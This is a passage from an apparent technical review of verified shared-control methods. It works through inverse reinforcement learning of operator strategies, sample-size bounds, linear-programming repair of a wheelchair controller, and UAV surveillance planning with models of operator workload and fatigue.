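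The choice of features matters for a safety calculation. A successful fit reproduces the crash rate in the log if "in the same cell as the cleaner" is one of the features. If the only features are distances, the fit reproduces the average distances, but its crash rate may be too high or too low, because two people can keep the same average distance from the cleaner while one of them has many more close calls. Cubuktepe and colleagues name the two distances only as examples, and Jansen and colleagues don't name any features.

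### A one-step example

Suppose an operator comes to the same junction 100 times. The direct route is one unit shorter than the detour, and the operator takes it 70 times. With a single feature, the length saved, and a weight w, the model's probability for the direct route is

exp(w · d) / (exp(w · d) + 1),

where d is the difference in length.

At w = 0, the model predicts 50 direct choices out of 100. The observed count is 20 higher, so w has to rise. At w = 0.5, the model predicts 62, which is still 8 too few. At w = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, it predicts 70, which matches the observed count, so the search stops.

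Suppose the operator reaches a junction that does not appear in the log, where the direct route saves two units. Each unit multiplies the odds of taking the direct route by 7/3, so two units give odds of 49 to 9, or a predicted probability of about 84 per cent. At three units, the prediction is 93 per cent. IRL can fill in thousands of states from a short log because the same weights apply everywhere and every state has features, even if nobody has been there.

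Copying observed frequencies gives the same 70 per cent at the first junction but no prediction at the second. The modeller has to assume probabilities there, such as the equal ones that Carr and colleagues used, and the assumption affects the safety calculation. If the direct route at the second junction leads to a crash with probability 0.3 and the detour with probability 0.05, an even split gives a crash probability of 0.175, while the IRL prediction gives 0.26.

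The IRL figure depends on the assumption that the odds grow by the same factor with every unit. Some people instead have a threshold, so they choose more or less by whim when the direct route saves one unit but always take it when it saves two. For such a person the true crash probability at the second junction is 0.3. More visits to the first junction would not reveal this, since they would only confirm the 70 per cent. Even if the assumption is right, the uncertainty grows as the model extrapolates. With 100 choices, a 95 per cent interval for the frequency at the first junction runs from about 61 to 79 per cent, which becomes 71 to 93 per cent at the second.

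If the operator had taken the direct route all 100 times, no finite weight would fit, because the model never gives a probability of exactly 1. Ziebart and colleagues suggest a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, to allow for the uncertainty of small samples. The penalty also keeps the weight finite here. Without the penalty, the learned strategy would practically rule out any mistake the operator had not yet made.

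Where the log has hundreds of commands for one state, copying the command frequencies from the log gives the better estimate, since it assumes nothing about what the operator likes. An 8 × 8 room will have few such states, because even 1,060 commands spread over 2,304 states average less than half a command per state. It makes sense to use the few well-covered states to test weights fitted on the rest of the log. If those weights predict that the operator goes straight 84 per cent of the time in a state where the operator always does, the features or the formula are wrong.

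### What 265 or 1,060 samples guarantee

Cubuktepe and colleagues' figure of 1,060 samples is for an error of at most 0.05 in the probability of meeting the specification, with 99 per cent confidence. For an error of 0.1, Jansen and colleagues ask for 265. Both numbers follow from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent yes-or-no results with the same underlying probability p, it states that

P(|observed share − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

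Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for n gives

n = ln(200) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 this is 264.9, and for ε = 0.05 it is 1,059.7. Halving the error takes four times the data, so an error of 0.01 would take about 26,500 samples. (Jansen and colleagues print the exponent without the square, but their figure of 265 requires it.)

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a sample. Both papers define it as one command, although Cubuktepe and colleagues also call the 1,060 samples "demonstrations". Only a whole trip can meet or violate the requirement to reach the target without a crash, so the inequality applies directly only if each sample is a trip. A trip from corner to corner of the grid takes around 14 moves, so 1,060 such trips would take about 15,000 commands.

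If the 1,060 samples are commands, they make up only about 75 completed trips, for which the inequality gives an error of 0.19. If the participant with the value of 0.546 had made 75 trips, the true probability could lie anywhere between 0.36 and 0.73 at 99 per cent confidence. That range includes the required 0.7, so the designer could not conclude that this person needs assistance.

Commands on one trip come from different states, and each depends on where the previous ones led. They aren't repeated draws with one probability, so Hoeffding's bound for such draws doesn't directly cover them. Even if a designer knew every action probability to within 0.05, small errors could add up over a trip. The bound on behaviour shifts from the five-state example allows 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 for an unassisted trip of 14 moves. A fit with only two weights may well do much better, because all the commands contribute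 to the same two numbers, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't show that it does. For details, both papers refer to Ziebart's (2010) thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which used far more data (more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and several weeks of people walking about indoors).

The designer needs IRL because the assistance requires a probability for each action in each state. Counting the successes in 1,060 recorded trips is enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.05, but it doesn't give those probabilities.

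Under either reading, the inequality covers only sampling error, which arises when the recorded trips happen to be unrepresentative. It assumes that the results come from the same process the designer wants to predict. A missing feature, or an operator with a threshold, produces an error that a longer log does not remove. A user who misjudges how the chair responds also distorts the weights, because IRL treats the resulting commands as evidence of what the user wants. The wheelchair papers rule this out by assuming that participants issue every command to meet the specification. The more a user's behaviour changes after the recording, the less relevant the sample becomes. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how likely any of these problems is.

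### Several rewards can explain the same choices

In the one-step example, the rewards for the direct route and the detour could be 0.85 and 0, or 100.85 and 100. Only the difference affects the probabilities, so we can't tell from any log which pair is correct. This kind of ambiguity is harmless because the probabilities at the next junction also depend only on the difference.

Ambiguity between features is a bigger problem. Suppose that in the room where the commands were recorded, the shorter route always ran closer to the window, and the two features always differed by the same amount. A user who likes short routes and one who likes the window would produce the same log. Any two weights that add up to 0.85 fit that log equally well, so the maximum-entropy principle determines a single strategy but not a single pair of weights.

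All these weights give the same probability for every action, and so the same crash probability and the same assistance. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which weights are right as long as the room, the target, and the way the chair and the cleaner move stay the same. Under those conditions, IRL can be used in a safety calculation without revealing what the person really wants.

In another room, the shorter route may lead away from the window. The user would then take it 70 per cent of the time if all the weight is on length, 30 per cent if it is all on the window, and 50 per cent if the weight is shared equally. The old log is consistent with all three. The transfer learning that Cubuktepe and colleagues propose can't determine which is right, because the shorter route and the window lay in the same direction in the first room. The remedy is to record the person in situations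 that separate the features, such as a few trips where the short route and the window lie in opposite directions, since a dozen commands from these situations are more informative about the weights than another thousand from the first room.

Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, use IRL more narrowly, so its mistakes are less serious. Their robot has hard requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as patrolling certain places. IRL learns a single number from the operator, which sets how much extra travel the robot should accept to meet the soft requirements better. The hard requirements don't depend on that number. The controller multiplies the operator's steering command by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the hard requirements hold for all possible human inputs. If IRL gets the preference wrong,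 the robot patrols too much or too little, but it should not hit anything as long as its model of the surroundings is right.

The wheelchair method can't separate the two in this way because its safety calculation uses the learned strategy. But using that strategy lets it leave the operator more influence in dangerous places, where a controller that accounts for every possible input has to turn the command down.

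### Learning from fewer interactions

Recent work tries to reduce the data needed by choosing what to ask users. In one approach, people compare two settings of a device. Arens and colleagues used such comparisons in 2025 to adjust a soft back exosuit, a wearable device that helps with lifting. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, object that such methods typically find a good setting without learning why the user prefers it, so a new device requires new trials.

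Their own method learns two models at once. One predicts a setting's effects on the user, such as how much energy walking will take. The other infers from the user's comparisons how much the user values each effect. In each round, the user tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. The algorithm chooses the setting likely to help most in resolving comparisons that are still close to 50/50, allowing for the fact that its predictions of the effects may still be poor.

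Park and Collins tested this on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each. To predict 90 per cent of preferences correctly, the method needed 413 comparisons, against 563 for an established way of choosing informative questions and 958 for random ones. At an assumed two minutes per comparison, 413 comparisons take almost 14 hours, about 18 hours less than with random questions. The test set included many pairs that the simulated users barely distinguished. For pairs with a clearer difference, about 50 comparisons were enough. These would take an hour and 40 minutes, which a patient might tolerate.

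In the simulations, a reward that was linear in the features, like the one in the wheelchair papers, stopped improving before it reached 90 per cent, however many comparisons it received, while a more flexible reward kept improving. However, the simulated users were designed to have nonlinear preferences, and real wheelchair users' preferences may be simpler. Leaving out a relevant outcome also raised the error sharply, whereas adding irrelevant ones raised it only modestly. A designer who has some reason to suspect that the window matters to the user should therefore include it, even if unsure.

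The learned reward also transferred to new restrictions on the device. Park and Collins restricted four of the eight device parameters in 210 different ways, and each time the algorithm chose a new setting without further questions. Their method came closest to the best achievable result under these restrictions, but without them it did about as well as the established way of choosing questions.

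None of this has yet involved a real person. In the simulation, users' physical responses change with practice, and the algorithm accounts for this by giving recent trials more weight, but the users' preferences stay the same. The wheelchair poses a further problem because comparisons show which of two outcomes a user prefers after experiencing both, whereas the crash probability depends on the commands the user issues beforehand, including mistaken ones. Fifty well-chosen comparisons might establish whether the user cares about the window, but the designer would still need a log of commands to find out how often the same user steers into the cleaner.

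## Computing assistance for the wheelchair that meets a safety requirement

The participant whose fitted strategy appears in both wheelchair papers would reach the target without a crash with probability 0.546, but the specification requires at least 0.7. A controller could meet the specification by ignoring the participant, but control would then hardly be shared. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore look for the strategy that meets the specification with the least change to the operator strategy.

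They measure the change by the deviation, which is the largest difference in any action's probability across all 2,304 states. If the operator takes "up" in some state with probability 0.80 and the new strategy takes it with probability 0.77, the difference is 0.03. The papers call the new strategy the repaired strategy. This is the blended strategy the chair will carry out, and the designer works out the assistance strategy from it at the end.

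The same kind of calculation can also be used for explanation. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes how Kobialka and colleagues compute the smallest change to a strategy that would make a desirable outcome likely. They want to explain what would have had to be different, so nobody has to carry out the changed strategy.

### Visit counts instead of probabilities

A made-up example with a single cell shows where the difficulty lies. The chair stands near the exit, and the operator can steer "up" or "right". Steering up takes the chair to the exit with probability 0.7 and into the cleaner with probability 0.2. Otherwise the chair stays where it is and the operator chooses again. Steering right is slower but safer, with probability 0.3 for the exit, 0.05 for a crash and 0.65 for staying put. If p is the probability of "up", the chair reaches the exit with probability

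(0.3 + 0.4p) / (0.35 + 0.55p).

The numerator is the probability that a given move reaches the exit, and the denominator is the probability that it ends the trip, successfully or not. For an operator with p = 0.8, the result is 0.785. Suppose the specification requires 0.8.

One fraction is easy to handle, but in the full room each state's probability of success depends on those of the states around it. The equations therefore multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown success probabilities, and solvers have trouble with thousands of such products.

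The way round this is to change the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per trip that the chair is in state s and takes action a. The papers call this the occupancy measure; "visit count" is plainer. In the example, every visit to the cell is either the start of the trip or follows a move that left the chair in place, so

x(up) + x(right) = 1 + 0.1 · x(up) + 0.65 · x(right).

This is a flow constraint, which balances arrivals against departures. The requirement to reach the exit becomes

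0.7 · x(up) + 0.3 · x(right) ≥ 0.8.

Both lines are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so the problem is linear. Setting both counts to 0.8 satisfies the flow constraint and meets the requirement exactly. The chair then makes 1.6 moves per trip on average, and half of them are "up". For any state that the chair visits, dividing an action's count by the state's total gives the probability of that action, which here is p = 0.5.

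For the whole room there is one flow constraint per state:

sum of x(s, a) over all actions = start(s) + sum of P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a) over all s′ and a,

where start(s) is 1 for the state in which the trip begins and 0 for all others. A trip ends when the chair arrives at the target, so the expected number of arrivals there equals the probability of success, which must be at least 0.7. A chair that crashes drops out of the count. Further requirements are cheap to add. The average number of moves per trip, for example, is the sum of all the visit counts, so a limit on it takes one more line.

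### Finding the smallest deviation by bisection

The designer still has to keep the result close to the operator strategy h. Write n(s) for the total number of visits to state s, and let d be the largest change allowed in any action probability. In terms of visit counts, the limit is

|x(s, a) − h(s, a) · n(s)| ≤ d · n(s).

(The 2020 paper misplaces an index in the middle term, but its derivation gives this version.) In the one-cell example, a limit of 0.25 means that at least 55 per cent of the moves must still be "up".

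If d is a known number, such as 0.25, this constraint is linear too, and a solver can check whether any set of visit counts satisfies all the constraints. If d is unknown, the right-hand side multiplies two unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. However, a strategy that stays within one limit also stays within every larger one, so we can try a value for d, check whether a solution exists, and then try a smaller value if it does or a larger value if it doesn't.

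Bisection finds the smallest workable limit on the deviation by halving the remaining interval each time. In the one-cell example, a limit of 0.5 works, but 0.25 doesn't, because the chair then succeeds with probability 0.797 at best. The limits 0.375 and 0.3125 work, 0.28125 fails, and the search closes in on 0.3. Ten rounds locate the smallest deviation to within 0.001. Agrawal and Boyd call problems of this kind quasiconvex. The solutions within any fixed limit form a convex set, so a sequence of convex problems solves the whole problem even if it is not itself convex.

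Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy meets the specification and that its deviation is the smallest possible, up to the chosen tolerance. They show that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The search assumes that at least one strategy meets the specification. A single linear program can check this beforehand. For example, if the best controller reaches the target with probability 0.65, no strategy can meet a requirement of 0.7, however much deviation is allowed.

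If the blended strategy never visits a state, the count and the total for that state are both zero, so the division at the end fails and the optimisation leaves the assistance there undefined. A designer should assign the safest available action to such states, since an operator who starts behaving differently may well take the chair into one.

### The nonlinear program and greedy repair of 2016

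Jansen and colleagues had stated the problem directly in terms of probabilities. Their program has unknowns for the assistance strategy, the blended strategy, the change in each action probability and the probability of a bad outcome from each state. It describes the problem correctly, but it multiplies unknowns together, which using visit counts avoids, and they found it feasible only for very small examples.

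*A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* (Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2015) describes the shortcut used for the wheelchair. The algorithm starts from the Markov chain that results when the operator steers alone. A model checker computes the probability of a bad outcome from every state. The algorithm then picks a state, shifts some probability from its more dangerous successors to its less dangerous ones, and runs the model checker again, repeating these steps until the chain meets the requirement.

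Pathak and colleagues illustrate a repair step with a robot that tries to catch an object moving at random between two places, where a catch at the second place is dangerous. At first the robot stays or moves with equal probability, and if it and the object start in different places, the probability of a dangerous catch is 1/2. The repair step raises the robot's probability of staying at the first place to 0.7. The probability of a dangerous catch then falls to 1/3 if the robot starts at the first place and to 4/9 if it starts at the second, even though its behaviour at the second place has not changed.

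They prove that such a step never makes any state more dangerous. To choose where to intervene, their implementation follows the most probable path to the bad outcome and gives priority to states near its end, because changing one of these later would alter the danger of every state before it and might undo an earlier repair. But this choice ignores how far the strategy has already moved from the original, so the algorithm can end with a larger deviation than necessary.

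After the repair, Jansen and colleagues insert the computed success probabilities into their original program as fixed numbers. This removes the products of variables, so a linear solver can find the assistance strategy. The strategy meets the specification, but its deviation is an upper bound on the smallest possible deviation.

### A blended strategy that no assistance can produce

With m for the blended strategy, h for the operator strategy and b for the operator weight, the blending formula gives the assistance strategy g as

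g(s, a) = (m(s, a) − b(s) · h(s, a)) / (1 − b(s)).

In the one-cell example, m is 0.5 for "up" and h is 0.8. With an operator weight of 0.5, the assistance takes "up" with probability (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. With a weight of 0.7, the formula gives −0.2, which is not a valid probability, because the operator's commands already produce "up" in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of moves and the controller can only add to that share.

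A valid assistance strategy therefore exists only if

m(s, a) ≥ b(s) · h(s, a) for every state and action.

The 2016 program includes the assistance strategy among its unknowns and keeps its probabilities between 0 and 1, so it always meets this condition. The 2020 program computes the blended strategy without using the operator weights, and Cubuktepe and colleagues derive the assistance only afterwards. Their theorem still holds for the blended strategy, but the wheelchair may be unable to carry out that strategy with the weights the designer chose.

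A blended strategy can deviate only slightly from the operator's and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose an operator steers towards the cleaner 2 per cent of the time in some cell. A deviation limit of 0.03 allows the blended strategy to drop that action altogether, but if the operator has any weight in the cell, the chair will sometimes obey the command. The problem arises with rare and dangerous actions, which are the ones a repair tends to remove.

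The remedy is one more line for each state and action:

x(s, a) ≥ b(s) · h(s, a) · n(s).

Both b and h are known in advance, so the constraint is linear and the bisection works as before. The solver may now have to correct the operator more strongly in other cells, which can increase the deviation. If no limit on the deviation works, the weights are too high. This happens from 0.6 upwards in the five-state example and at 0.7 in the one-cell example, where the chair succeeds with probability at most 0.796.

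A designer who hasn't yet chosen the weights can omit the extra constraint. After the optimisation, the largest possible weight in each state is the smallest ratio of m to h over the actions. For the single cell this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The largest weight gives the operator the most direct influence, but also makes the chair most sensitive to changes in the operator's behaviour.

### Results for the wheelchair

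On the 8 × 8 grid, greedy repair changed the participant's action probabilities by up to 0.15, while bisection needed a change of only 0.03. The difference was greater on larger grids. The figures below come from Cubuktepe and colleagues' 2020 paper, except for the row with 3,600 states, which comes from their 2019 preprint.

| States | Greedy repair, seconds | Greedy repair, deviation | Bisection, seconds | Bisection, deviation |
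|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 14 | 0.145 | 31 | 0.031 |
| 3,600 | 24 | 0.231 | 45 | 0.042 |
| 14,400 | 251 | 0.339 | 452 | 0.050 |
| 40,000 | 913 | 0.373 | 1,682 | 0.048 |

Bisection takes about twice as long as greedy repair to finish, 28 minutes for the largest grid, but it matches greedy repair's deviation much earlier, after 8 seconds on the smallest grid and 336 seconds on the largest. The two methods may have run on different computers, which would affect the times but not the deviations. The greedy times for the first three grids agree to the hundredth of a second with those in the 2016 paper, which came from a 2.3 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory. The later paper doesn't specify which computer ran the bisection.

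The 2016 paper by Jansen and colleagues gives the deviation for an 8 × 8 grid with one obstacle as 0.27 in the text but 0.15 in the table. The two figures may come from different runs, since the table covers several operator strategies. The later paper uses 0.15. Bisection does better by a factor of five if 0.15 is right, or nine if 0.27 is right.

Changes of at most 0.03 in the action probabilities can raise the probability of success from 0.546 to 0.7 because they accumulate over the trip. With four actions, up to 0.06 of probability can move from worse actions to better ones in every state. Over a trip of 14 moves, the bound on behaviour shifts from the five-state example then allows an improvement of up to 0.84, far more than the 0.154 required.

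The measure of deviation also favours this kind of solution. Once a change of 0.03 is allowed anywhere, making it everywhere does not increase the measured deviation, even if that includes cells where the operator needs no help. A single firm correction next to the cleaner would count as a much larger deviation. Some users might prefer a chair that intervenes firmly twice per trip to one that interferes slightly at every move, but neither paper reports asking them. Cubuktepe and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing visit counts instead of probabilities, which keeps changes smaller in states the chair visits often and permits larger ones in states it rarely enters.

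In the earlier experiment, the assistance strategy alone would succeed with probability 0.906, and blending it with the operator strategy gave 0.747. Jansen and colleagues then let the same participant drive with the assistance switched on. They report that it mostly corrected the participant's intentionally bad choices, but do not give the number of trips or the crash rate. The figure of roughly 70 per cent of runs without a crash comes from simulating the blended strategy. Such a simulation draws its moves from the same model as the proof, so it can reveal a programming error but not a wrong assumption about the person.

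A participant who steers badly on purpose is also no longer following the fitted strategy. The trial therefore gives some evidence of how the assistance handles unexpected behaviour, which the theorem doesn't cover, but it doesn't show how the participant would have driven when trying to reach the exit.

The computation ran out of memory with a second vacuum cleaner in the 8 × 8 room, probably because the model had too many states. The model with one cleaner has 2,304 states, consistent with 64 positions for the chair times 36 for the cleaner. With two cleaners it has 82,944 states, 36 times as many, and the number of transitions rises from 36,864 to more than 5.3 million. A third cleaner would presumably multiply the states by 36 again. Bisection doesn't solve this problem, since it requires visit counts for every state. Real rooms contain several moving people, so a designer would have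 to leave most of them out of the model or treat nearby ones separately.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that the blended strategy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.7 in the MDP. This guarantee applies to a real wheelchair user only if the MDP is correct, the operator strategy is accurate, the operator's choices depend only on the current state, and the operator does not adapt to the assistance.

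The first condition holds in the experiments because the participants steered in a simulation that matches the MDP. In a hospital room, someone would have to measure how often the chair slips and how the cleaner moves.

The accuracy of the operator strategy matters more than one might expect from the small deviation. Suppose the operator weight is 0.5 everywhere and the assistance stays as designed. If the operator's probabilities shift by twice the size of the correction, in the opposite direction, the blended strategy returns to the original operator strategy and the probability of success falls back to 0.546. This shift is at most 0.06 for any action, and it is possible only if no probability would have to fall below zero. Even 1,060 commands in a single state determine one action probability only to within about 0.05. Errors of this size would rarely all point in the harmful direction,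 and random ones partly cancel out. A shift in how someone drives is less likely to cancel out, because the same habit affects many cells at once.

There may also be no margin to absorb such errors. Minimising the change gives no reason to exceed the required 0.7, whereas greedy repair happened to reach 0.747. A designer who wants a margin should set the requirement higher, at say 0.75, and accept a larger deviation.

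An operator who steers more carefully after a near miss chooses commands based on past events as well as the current state, so assistance can change how often the operator gives each command, as in the five-state example.

Cubuktepe and colleagues concede that their method does not cover an operator who adapts. For future work, they propose using additional information, such as the task specification, to handle inconsistent commands. The limitation is common in the field. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) reports that formal methods for human–automation interaction mostly rely on static models of people or on models of how people ought to behave. It proposes using the cognitive architecture ACT-R to generate human behaviour, learning a finite-state model from that behaviour, then checking whether the automation can guarantee safety against everything the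 model allows. If it can't, the designer refines the model or changes what the automation can do. This approach replaces one fixed strategy with a set of possible behaviours, but the set can be no more accurate than ACT-R's simulation of a person.

Another option is to check the actual command at the last moment. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) point out that blending the operator's command with the controller's can produce an unsafe command even if both are collision-free. The wheelchair method deals with this by verifying the whole blended strategy at the design stage. Guler and colleagues instead place a filter after the blending, where the software converts the robot's desired motion into joint movements. The filter uses control barrier functions, conditions that keep a system within a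 set of safe positions. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study, it reduced the time spent violating the safety limits and kept the robot further from obstacles without harming task performance. Participants also reported more trust and less interference. Such a filter needs a model of the robot and its surroundings but doesn't need to predict what the operator will do next.

### What a safety case can claim

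A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the wheelchair's safety case, the theorem supports the claim that the chair reaches the exit without a crash with probability at least 0.7 if the room behaves like the MDP and the operator keeps choosing with the fitted probabilities. The theorem alone does not show that the chair is safe for this user, because each assumption needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the cleaner's movements, a test of the operator strategy on commands left out of the fit, and a comparison with commands recorded while the assistance is running. The comparison is the most important because the original log contains only unassisted driving.

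The designer can also compute the lowest probability of success over all possible operators, including those who remember, adapt or try to crash. Once the weights and the assistance strategy are fixed, the chair obeys each command with probability b(s) and otherwise follows the assistance. This gives a new MDP whose actions are the operator's commands, and an ordinary model checker can compute the minimum from it.

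In the one-cell example with a weight of 0.5, the chair succeeds with probability 0.8 for the modelled operator and at least 0.794 for any other operator. Neither wheelchair paper reports this minimum for the room, where it could be far below 0.7 because an operator with a high weight next to the cleaner can steer into the cleaner. If the minimum is too low, the designer can reduce the operator's weight in the most dangerous cells, recompute the assistance and check again.

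## Unmanned aircraft surveillance with a busy or tired operator

A surveillance flight lasts much longer than a 14-move wheelchair trip across a room, so its operator is more likely to tire and may have other work to do at the same time. Cubuktepe and colleagues modelled such an operator by fitting a strategy to recorded commands, as they did for the wheelchair. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, instead built their operator model by hand and included workload and fatigue in its state. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) is a journal article on the same approach.

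### An operator strategy fitted to simulated flights

Three participants flew patrols in AMASE, an Air Force Research Laboratory simulator for missions with one or more unmanned aircraft. They had to visit three regions repeatedly in a fixed order while avoiding restricted zones and two enemy aircraft. Cubuktepe and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to fit a strategy to each participant's commands. The features were the distances to the nearest restricted zone, the enemy aircraft and the next region. The model has 15,625 (25 × 25 × 25) states, so it probably distinguishes 25 positions for each of the three aircraft.

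The specification covers one leg of the patrol. After visiting the third region, for example, the aircraft must return to the first without crashing or entering a restricted zone, with probability at least 0.7. A full round has three legs. If each succeeded independently with probability 0.7, the round would succeed with probability 0.34. At 0.9 per leg, the probability would be 0.73. To guarantee a success rate for the whole patrol, a designer has to include the whole patrol in the specification, and the model then also has to record which region comes next.

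According to the paper, the operator strategy "violates the specification with a probability of 0.496". Read literally, this means that the operator succeeds with probability 0.504. But the corresponding figure for the wheelchair is a probability of success, so 0.496 may be one too. Under both readings, the operator's probability of success is well below 0.7.

Greedy repair met the requirement of 0.7 by changing action probabilities by up to 0.418, while bisection met it with changes of up to 0.038. Greedy repair took 481 seconds and bisection took 749. When Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the requirement to 0.9, greedy repair had found no solution after 45 rounds and an hour of running. Bisection found one in 780 seconds, with changes of up to 0.093.

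They then limited the expected time to reach the next region. The last column of the table follows from the blending formula and is not in the paper. With operator weight b, blending can change an action's probability by at most 1 − b, so a change of 0.598 in some state requires an operator weight of at most 0.402 there.

| Required probability | Limit on expected time | Deviation | Largest possible operator weight in the most changed state |
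|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 0.054 | 0.946 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.126 | 0.874 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.163 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.598 | 0.402 |

The deviation rises from 0.054 to 0.598 between the most lenient and the strictest combination of time limit and required probability. At a required probability of 0.7, tightening the time limit alone raises it from 0.054 to 0.380. Raising the required probability from 0.7 to 0.9 with the time limit at 80 adds only 0.046. In this mission, a stricter time limit therefore reduces the operator's influence far more than a stricter safety requirement does. The time limit applies only to the average, so a strategy with an expected time of 20 may still take 60 on some legs.

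The paper does not report how many commands the participants issued, how long they flew or whose strategy these results describe. The features contain only distances, so the fitted operator behaves the same on the first patrol as on the fiftieth. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the operator less weight in states where the fitted strategy is less likely to succeed, but the weights do not fall as the operator tires.

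### An operator built from skill, workload and fatigue

When Feng and colleagues wrote, a surveillance mission of this kind needed at least two people, one to fly the aircraft and one to steer its camera. In their scenario, the aircraft does most of the flying and a single operator handles the camera. The map has six waypoints to photograph, nine points along the roads between them, and eight angles from which to approach each waypoint. This gives the aircraft 63 possible positions.

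The operator is a Markov chain that runs through the same steps at every waypoint:

1. The workload is low or high, with probability 0.5 each.
2. The operator takes an image, which is good with a probability that depends on skill, workload and fatigue.
3. If the image is bad, the aircraft circles for 10 time units and the operator tries again from step 1.
4. If the image is good, the aircraft leaves. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator picks the next road according to fixed probabilities. Elsewhere the aircraft's controller picks it.

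The model represents skill with two starting values for accuracy, such as 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. It represents fatigue with a counter k, which records how many images the operator has taken since the mission began. Until k reaches a threshold T, accuracy stays at its starting value. From then on, the model multiplies it by a discount factor f, for example 0.7. The counter stops at T, which keeps the number of states finite.

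Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and describe their parameters as "fictional numbers" that follow trends in human-factors research. In that research, people make more errors under stress and fewer when they are skilled. One study of vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals, found that response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of their initial value. A discount factor of 0.7 is at the lower end of that range, but the sudden drop at a threshold is a simplification.

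The model's treatment of workload is less well supported. It assumes that operators are never more accurate under high workload than under low workload. Wang and Pinto point out that workload has no generally accepted formal definition and that performance can also suffer when people have too little to do. A designer could add a third workload level for boredom, but would need evidence of how often operators are bored and how much they miss when they are.

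Repeated attempts may not be equally likely to succeed either. *Operator choice modeling for collaborative UAV visual search tasks* models an operator's work as a queue of search tasks, and mentions earlier experiments in which the probability of detecting a target fell as the search went on. The study therefore examines whether operators do better if they can put a difficult image aside and return to it later. In Feng and colleagues' chain, a fifth attempt at the same waypoint is as likely to succeed as the first, unless the operator has passed the fatigue threshold in between.

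### Computing a flight plan for each operator

The next step joins the operator's chain to an MDP of the aircraft. The two models move together whenever the aircraft circles or flies on, and the combined model has around 60,000 states. The operator's choices already have probabilities, so the only choices left open are the aircraft's. The fastest plan then follows from one equation per state:

time(s) = smallest value, over the aircraft's actions a, of duration(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · time(s′).

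The expected time remaining from a state is the duration of the best action plus the average time remaining afterwards. The model checker PRISM solves these equations, one for each state, and the best actions make up the flight plan. To plan for another operator, the designer changes the operator's probabilities and runs the calculation again.

Feng and colleagues show the effect with a mission that starts at waypoint 1, must also cover waypoints 2 and 6, and should use as little fuel as possible. If a cautious operator always avoids restricted zones when choosing a road at a checkpoint, the best plan is to visit waypoint 6 first, return through waypoint 1 and then fly to waypoint 2. The whole route uses 8 units of fuel. If the operator always takes the road from waypoint 2 that leads through a restricted zone to waypoint 6, the best plan is to visit waypoint 2 first, and the mission uses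 only 5 units.

Unlike the assistance in the AMASE study, the controller here plans around what the operator is likely to do. There is no blending, and nobody corrects the operator at a checkpoint. With the second operator, the controller exploits a dangerous habit, since the shorter route exists only because this person will send the aircraft through the zone. This plan is better by the standard of the specification, which covers only fuel.

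The remedy is to count flights through restricted zones as a second objective. For an operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. A plan that avoids these zones altogether takes at least 1,040 time units. PRISM can compute the whole range of best compromises between these two plans, and the operator can choose one before the flight.

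These compromises changed most when Feng and colleagues varied the operator's probabilities of picking each road. Image accuracy mattered less, and fatigue appeared to matter least. The road probabilities are also the hardest numbers to take from general research on vigilance, because they depend on the person and the map. Feng and colleagues suggest collecting them in a library of behaviour patterns, such as how often an operator chooses the bridge at a certain kind of crossing, but this library is hypothetical in their paper.

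Fatigue also has a small effect because it adds little time to the mission. A rested operator with these accuracies gets a good image 85 per cent of the time on average, so the aircraft spends 10 × 0.15/0.85, or about 1.8, time units circling at each waypoint. With a discount factor of 0.7, the average accuracy drops to 59.5 per cent and circling takes 6.8 time units. The difference is 5 units per waypoint, while each flight leg takes 60. The standard operator also tires only after ten images, and a mission with three waypoints will usually need fewer. Fatigue could matter much more on a longer mission or where a bad image has worse consequences than a short delay.

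### What an average strategy hides

Suppose the aircraft can circle only once at each waypoint before it attracts attention, so the operator has two attempts. The specification requires a good image with probability at least 0.9 at every waypoint. This requirement is made up, but the accuracies are those from the previous example. The operator tires halfway through the waypoints.

A designer who ignores fatigue might record the first image at each waypoint and fit a single accuracy to all of them. The result would be (0.85 + 0.595)/2 = 0.7225. The probability of at least one good image in two attempts would then be

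1 − (1 − 0.7225)² = 0.923,

which meets the specification at every waypoint. A model with a fatigue counter gives different answers, leaving aside any waypoint at which the operator crosses the threshold between attempts:

- rested: 1 − 0.15² = 0.978
- tired: 1 − 0.405² = 0.836

The specification fails at half of the waypoints. The averaged model also overestimates the average, giving 0.923 instead of 0.907, because a second attempt is less likely to make up for a failed first attempt when both are likely to fail.

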